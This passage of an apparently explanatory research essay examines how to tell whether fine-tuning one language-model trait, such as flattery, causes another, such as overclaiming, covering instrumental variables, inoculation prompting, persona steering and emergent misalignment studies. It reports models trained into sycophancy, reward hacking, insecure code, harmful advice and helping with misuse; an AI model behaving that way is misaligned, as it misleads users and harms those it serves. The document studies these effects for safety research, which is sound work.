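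Fine-tuning has the same two features. It shifts a trait without fixing its value, and ordinary training text contains cues about many behaviours, as Hunter and colleagues acknowledge of their own data. Eronen also worries that psychologists can realistically hold confounders fixed only for groups, and that group results do not show what causes what in one person. This worry applies less to language models, because a researcher can copy a single checkpoint and train it both ways.

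Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, prove that an algorithm can work out the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram even when interventions affect variables other than their targets, as the gene-editing tool CRISPR can when it alters other genes. The proof assumes that the researcher already knows which variables are directly linked, has good estimates of what each intervention is likely to hit, and sees what it actually hit. With CRISPR, the target gene's sequence gives clues about which other genes are at risk. Fine-tuning offers no such clues about which traits a dataset will change directly, and the researcher can't see afterwards which ones it did, because a 6-point rise in overclaiming looks the same whether the chats produced it directly or through flattery.

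### Datasets as instruments

Economists often face a treatment that they cannot assign at random, and look for something else that shifts it. This is an instrumental variable, or instrument. The chats could serve as an instrument for flattery if they meet three conditions:

- They change flattery.
- Their assignment is unrelated to anything else that affects overclaiming.
- They affect overclaiming only through flattery.

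The measured 20-point rise in flattery shows that the first condition holds, and drawing lots ensures the second. If the third, the exclusion condition, also holds and each point of flattery has the same effect, that effect is the ratio of the two changes, 6/20, or 0.30 points of overclaiming per point of flattery.

Now let τ be the true effect of a point of flattery, and δ the number of points that the chats add to overclaiming directly. The ratio is then

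(20τ + δ)/20 = τ + δ/20

The ratio is 0.30 if the true effect is 0.30 and there is no direct route, but it is also 0.30 if the true effect is zero and the direct route contributes 6 points. More runs would not distinguish these cases, because they would only measure the same ratio more precisely.

Several datasets can partly test whether the data affects overclaiming only through flattery. If it does, the change in overclaiming divided by the change in flattery should be about the same for each dataset. In the earlier example, the chat transcripts raised flattery by 30 and overclaiming by 20, a ratio of 0.67, while different data raised flattery by 30 and left overclaiming unchanged, a ratio of 0. Those ratios cannot both be the effect of a point of flattery. Matching ratios would be weaker evidence, since datasets from one teacher model may all mix compliments and boasts in the same proportion.

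Researchers can also keep the data and change the recipe. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on harmful advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave harmful advice there and in other domains, such as home repairs. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. On this scale, the two rates fell close to a straight line:

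position in the new domain = α + β × position in the trained domain

For medicine and home repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation across models and settings. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along the line. A researcher who varied only these settings might conclude that harmful medical advice has a fixed effect on harmful repair advice.

But the slope changed with the part of the model that Mukherjee and colleagues trained. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. β was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The last layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. Suppose training raises the rate of harmful medical advice from 50% to 84%, and the rate of harmful repair advice starts at 16%. With the first slope, the repair rate rises to about 36%, and with the second,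 to about 26%. The same increase in one trait therefore goes with different increases in another, depending on which layers are trained.

Sycophantic answers, by contrast, were about equally common in the trained and untrained domains, whichever layers the researchers trained. Sycophancy about law and sycophancy about finance may be closer to a single trait than harmful advice about medicine and harmful advice about repairs are.

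### Regressing one change on others

Some researchers look for mediators by measuring many traits before and after training and checking which changes predict the change of interest. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour. In an appendix, they examined why 13 fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, behaved worse than the original in conversations with an AI auditor. For each version in each of 100 scenarios, they subtracted the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's, which gave 1,300 sets of differences. They then regressed the change in each of three broad scores, labelled disappointing, concerning and needing attention, on the changes in 29 narrower behaviours.

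The 29 behaviours accounted for 87% of the variation in the concerning score and 81% and 82% in the other two scores. The best predictor was cooperation with human misuse. With the other 28 behaviours held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in that behaviour was associated with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in the concerning score.

Zeng and colleagues first ask which behaviours "co-move" with the broad scores, which can be answered with a regression. But they then call the best predictors "drivers" and describe the concerning score as "the most fully mediated" of the three. The regression does not justify these causal terms.

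One reason is that the same judge gave both the broad and narrow scores after reading the same conversation. If it marks a conversation as concerning because the model helped with misuse, the two scores partly reflect the same judgement. In one conversation, the model wrote a script that would run commands hidden in a data file, and the judge gave cooperation with misuse, concerning behaviour and disappointing behaviour 9 out of 10 each.

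Another reason is that fine-tuning lowered one of the top five positive drivers of the score for needing attention. That driver, inventing details of the input, fell by 0.117 points on average. Because its coefficient is positive, this fall predicts a lower score. The behaviour may help to predict which conversations got worse, but it cannot explain why the average score rose.

Separate judges would not solve the underlying problem, which is that assigning the data at random does not assign the mediator at random. Let Z be 1 for runs that include the flattering chats and 0 for the others, and suppose that

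A = 20Z + u + e

B = 6Z + u + e′

Here u is a chance feature of the run, such as the order of the examples, that shifts flattery and overclaiming in the same direction. The terms u, e and e′ are independent and have equal variances. A does not appear in the equation for B, so flattery has no effect on overclaiming, and all 6 points are a direct effect of the chats. But a regression of B on both Z and A gives A a coefficient of 0.5, because half of the variation in A within each group comes from u. The estimated effect through flattery is then 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, which leaves −4 for the direct effect. The developer would wrongly conclude that, apart from their effect through flattery, the chats reduce overclaiming.

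### Suppressing one trait

A better approach is to train on the same data while blocking the change in one trait. The results of such an experiment might look like this, with each change measured against a suitable control:

| Training | Change in flattery | Change in overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering chats | +20 | +6 |
| The same chats, with flattery suppressed | +2 | +5 |

If the effects are linear, then

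20τ + δ = 6

2τ + δ = 5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 18τ = 1, so each point of flattery adds about 0.06 points of overclaiming. The direct effect δ is about 4.9 points, so flattery accounts for only 1.1 of the 6 points. The instrumental-variable ratio of 0.30 was too high by a factor of more than five.

The calculation assumes that suppressing flattery does not change the dataset's direct effect on overclaiming. If the method of suppression also lowers overclaiming by 1 point other than through flattery, the true effect of flattery is zero. If it instead raises overclaiming by 2 points, the true effect is about 0.17 per point, three times the estimate. A partial check is to apply the same method to runs on neutral data and see whether overclaiming changes. This would miss an effect that appears only when the data contain boasts.

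The estimate also depends on a difference of one point. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier examples, the researcher would need 72 runs of each kind to reduce the typical error in that difference to half a point.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting suppresses a trait by adding an instruction that asks for it to the training prompts, leaving the training responses unchanged. The model is then tested without the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. After training with prompts that described the model as always speaking Spanish, it answered in English, but still often in capitals. It answered in Spanish, and almost never in capitals, when the training prompts had instead included an instruction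 to capitalise.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this. The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. Instructions unrelated to the behaviour worked much worse, so the difference between training and test prompts alone cannot explain the effect.

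Tan and colleagues also used the method on emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on odd but harmless aesthetic preferences. In all three cases, adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment that usually comes with the narrow behaviour, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour itself. A placebo prompt worded much like an effective one did not help.

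One of Wichers and colleagues' experiments comes close to the suppression design, although it had a different aim. They trained a small Gemma model on maths chats in which the user proposes a correct answer, and the assistant praises the user, confirms the answer and solves the problem. Because the user was always right in training, the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Adding a request for praise to the training prompts made the trained model praise users less, but most such requests left its agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. Praise therefore probably did little to cause agreement in this small model. Training prompts stating that the user was right were better at reducing agreement.

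Inoculation is an imprecise way to remove a trait, however. Inoculating against Spanish also weakened the habit of capitalising in GPT-4.1, but not in a Qwen model. Small changes in wording can also matter. In the Gemma experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Inoculated traits can return under other system prompts, so the method may hide a trait more than remove it. If flattery remains in the model, it could still affect overclaiming.

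Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, had mixed results with the method. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and in some runs the prompts described the code as a legitimate security exercise. These prompts reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% of responses to zero. But they also reduced the share of the model's coherent code that was insecure from 27.8% to 9.7%, so they suppressed the narrow behaviour along with the broad one. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model of each kind.

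### Persona interventions

Other researchers look for a pattern, or direction, in a model's activations that corresponds to a persona, a character with consistent behaviour. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes is called steering.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million simpler components. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in models trained on bad advice, tried steering with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest one responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned responses, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them.

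Drake and Eberstadt calculated a persona direction as the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned responses. They added this direction to a different model that shared only its pretraining, removed it from a misaligned model, and pushed a model away from it during training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a small set of directions, found by comparing a Qwen model's activations as it read identical responses after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The table gives the share of misaligned responses. The rows are not comparable with one another because the studies used different models and questions.

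| Intervention | Without it | With it | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to another model (Drake and Eberstadt) | 0.55% | 3.55% | 0.90% |
| Remove it from a model trained on bad medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Push away from it during training on bad medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Remove the set of directions throughout training on bad advice (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

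The random directions show that the effects do not come from disturbing the activations in general. The first effect is small but fairly consistent, since directions from three other training runs gave an average of 2.83%. The experiments are good evidence that something inside these models contributes to misalignment. It is present before fine-tuning, because Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had not yet been through any harmful training.

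Experiments that manipulate a persona direction provide much less evidence that one trait causes another, because a persona direction is not a trait. Nadaf's intervention prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data. The score for learning that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf points out that the two results are not independent, because both use the same alignment ratings. Still, an intervention that prevents both behaviours cannot show whether learning to give the bad advice causes broad misalignment.

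Drake and Eberstadt separated the two behaviours better when they removed their direction during training on insecure code. Among coherent prose responses, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model's tendency to write insecure code changed little. This result also comes from one run per condition.

In the third row, the attempt to block a route backfired, and misalignment doubled. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push by making the model rely more on the persona. Nadaf notes that removing a direction differs from pushing against it, which may explain the opposite results, though the models and training methods also differed. In either case, training adapts to whatever a researcher blocks, so the direct route may change.

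### Adding and removing links between traits

Another method changes the link between two traits instead of suppressing either one. It uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a researcher can attach to a model or detach. The researcher first trains an adapter that makes the model show trait A, then freezes the adapter. Next, the researcher trains the model's original weights, alternating between examples of trait B with the adapter attached and examples of normal behaviour with it detached. The finished model behaves normally without the adapter, but later training that produces A should now also produce B.

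In a small trial, this method linked writing in capitals to a love of owls in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A newly trained adapter for capitals, steering, and worked examples in capitals each made the model name the owl as its favourite animal. A system prompt telling the model to write in capitals did not have a strong effect. The link therefore seems to involve an internal state that usually accompanies capitals, rather than the capitals themselves.

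The same approach can weaken a link that already exists. The experimenter attached adapters trained on bad medical advice to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and trained the underlying weights to respond normally to prompts on other subjects. After five rounds, new training on bad financial advice produced broad misalignment in 26% of responses, compared with 50.9% before. The rate of bad financial advice stayed at about 90%. Because the same dataset produced the same narrow trait but about half the spillover, the strength of the link between two traits depends on the base model, and developers can change it.

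### Traits as causes or as readings of a persona

The claim that flattery causes overclaiming has to be about something inside the model that produces flattery. Evaluators normally ask each test question in a separate conversation, and the model's weights do not change between conversations, so a flattering answer to one question cannot cause a boastful answer to another.

One trait could still affect another in two cases. Within one conversation, a model's earlier text influences what it writes next, so a flattering opening could lead to a boast. In reinforcement learning, a model that has become flattering produces different responses to be scored, and the resulting rewards could affect how much it later overclaims.

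Outside these cases, many researchers explain linked traits by a shared persona. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens a character that would give such advice, and the character's other behaviours come with it. Flattery and overclaiming might similarly come from one persona. They could then rise and fall together even if changing one directly had no effect on the other.

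Whether flattery causes overclaiming may depend partly on what "flattery" means. If the word names an internal disposition that also produces boasts, then flattery does cause overclaiming. That usage would be harmless if every way of raising flattery had the same effect on overclaiming. But Mukherjee and colleagues found different slopes for different layers, and Hunter and colleagues found that spillover varied with the training method, so a trait score alone does not determine what else will change.

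The evidence for a single persona behind many traits is also mixed. In its favour, Nadaf found that the persona directions from four domains, including code and sports, had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 600 times what random directions would give. But random directions are a weak comparison, and directions for formal and casual writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801.

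Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap after correcting for the fact that activations vary far more in some directions than in others. They compared personas from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, finance and sports advice. The code and medical personas had a similarity of 0.27, where 1 means identical directions, and the other five pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12. The correction reduced the similarity between the finance and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. When the researchers repeated the training on code with new seeds, the resulting personas had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise does not explain the low scores.

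Steering results also differ between components. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the component for questionable characters made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factual, whereas a component for sarcasm did. No single component produced the same mix of misbehaviour as any fine-tuned model.

Hunter and colleagues also checked whether the six behavioural factors from the earlier version of their experiment appeared in that version's activation changes. Only empathy appeared more clearly than chance would explain. They examined one layer and used 50 neutral prompts, so the other factors may exist elsewhere in the model. Overall, several partly overlapping personas fit these findings better than one does.

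### Internal mediators and external common causes

A shared persona resembles the common causes discussed earlier, except for where it sits:

**training → persona → flattery and overclaiming**

The persona is inside the model, and training changes it. A developer who strengthens it raises both traits, so the spillover is real even though flattery does not cause the other trait. By contrast, a popular dataset is outside the model, so it does not affect a new variant trained on other data.

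The table shows what each arrangement predicts, assuming that the new data contain no boasts.

| Arrangement | New data raise flattery | A researcher suppresses only the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery causes overclaiming | Overclaiming rises | Overclaiming falls |
| One persona produces both | Overclaiming rises if the new data strengthen the persona | Overclaiming does not change |
| A popular dataset taught both | Overclaiming does not change | Overclaiming does not change |

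The check that uses several datasets as instruments also cannot rule out a shared persona. If each unit of the persona adds 2 points of flattery and 0.6 points of overclaiming, every dataset that works only through the persona gives a ratio of 0.30. That ratio would reliably predict the results of further datasets of that kind, but it would not be the effect of flattery on overclaiming. In the invented suppression experiment, overclaiming fell only from 6 to 5 when flattery fell from 20 to 2. Either a shared persona or boasts in the chats would explain most of that result.

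### When the dataset effect is enough

Developers can reasonably reply that they often do not need to know this. Someone deciding whether to include the flattering chats needs to know that they add 6 points of overclaiming to the finished model, which a controlled experiment with the actual data and recipe can measure. The decision does not depend on whether 1.1 or all 6 of those points came through flattery.

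How much of the effect came through flattery matters when the developer wants to change something the experiment did not cover. Rewriting the chats to remove the compliments would reduce overclaiming by about 1 point if the direct effect is 4.9 points, but by all 6 points if the whole effect came through flattery. A developer who plans to increase flattery with different chats also cannot assume that overclaiming will rise by 0.30 points for each point of flattery.

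Even then, testing the proposed change is often easier than working out the route. A developer considering an inoculation prompt can train with it and measure the result, which in the invented example is 2 points of flattery and 5 of overclaiming. This measures the effect of another dataset and requires no assumption about what the prompt did to the direct route. Knowing the route would mainly save the developer from testing every new dataset.
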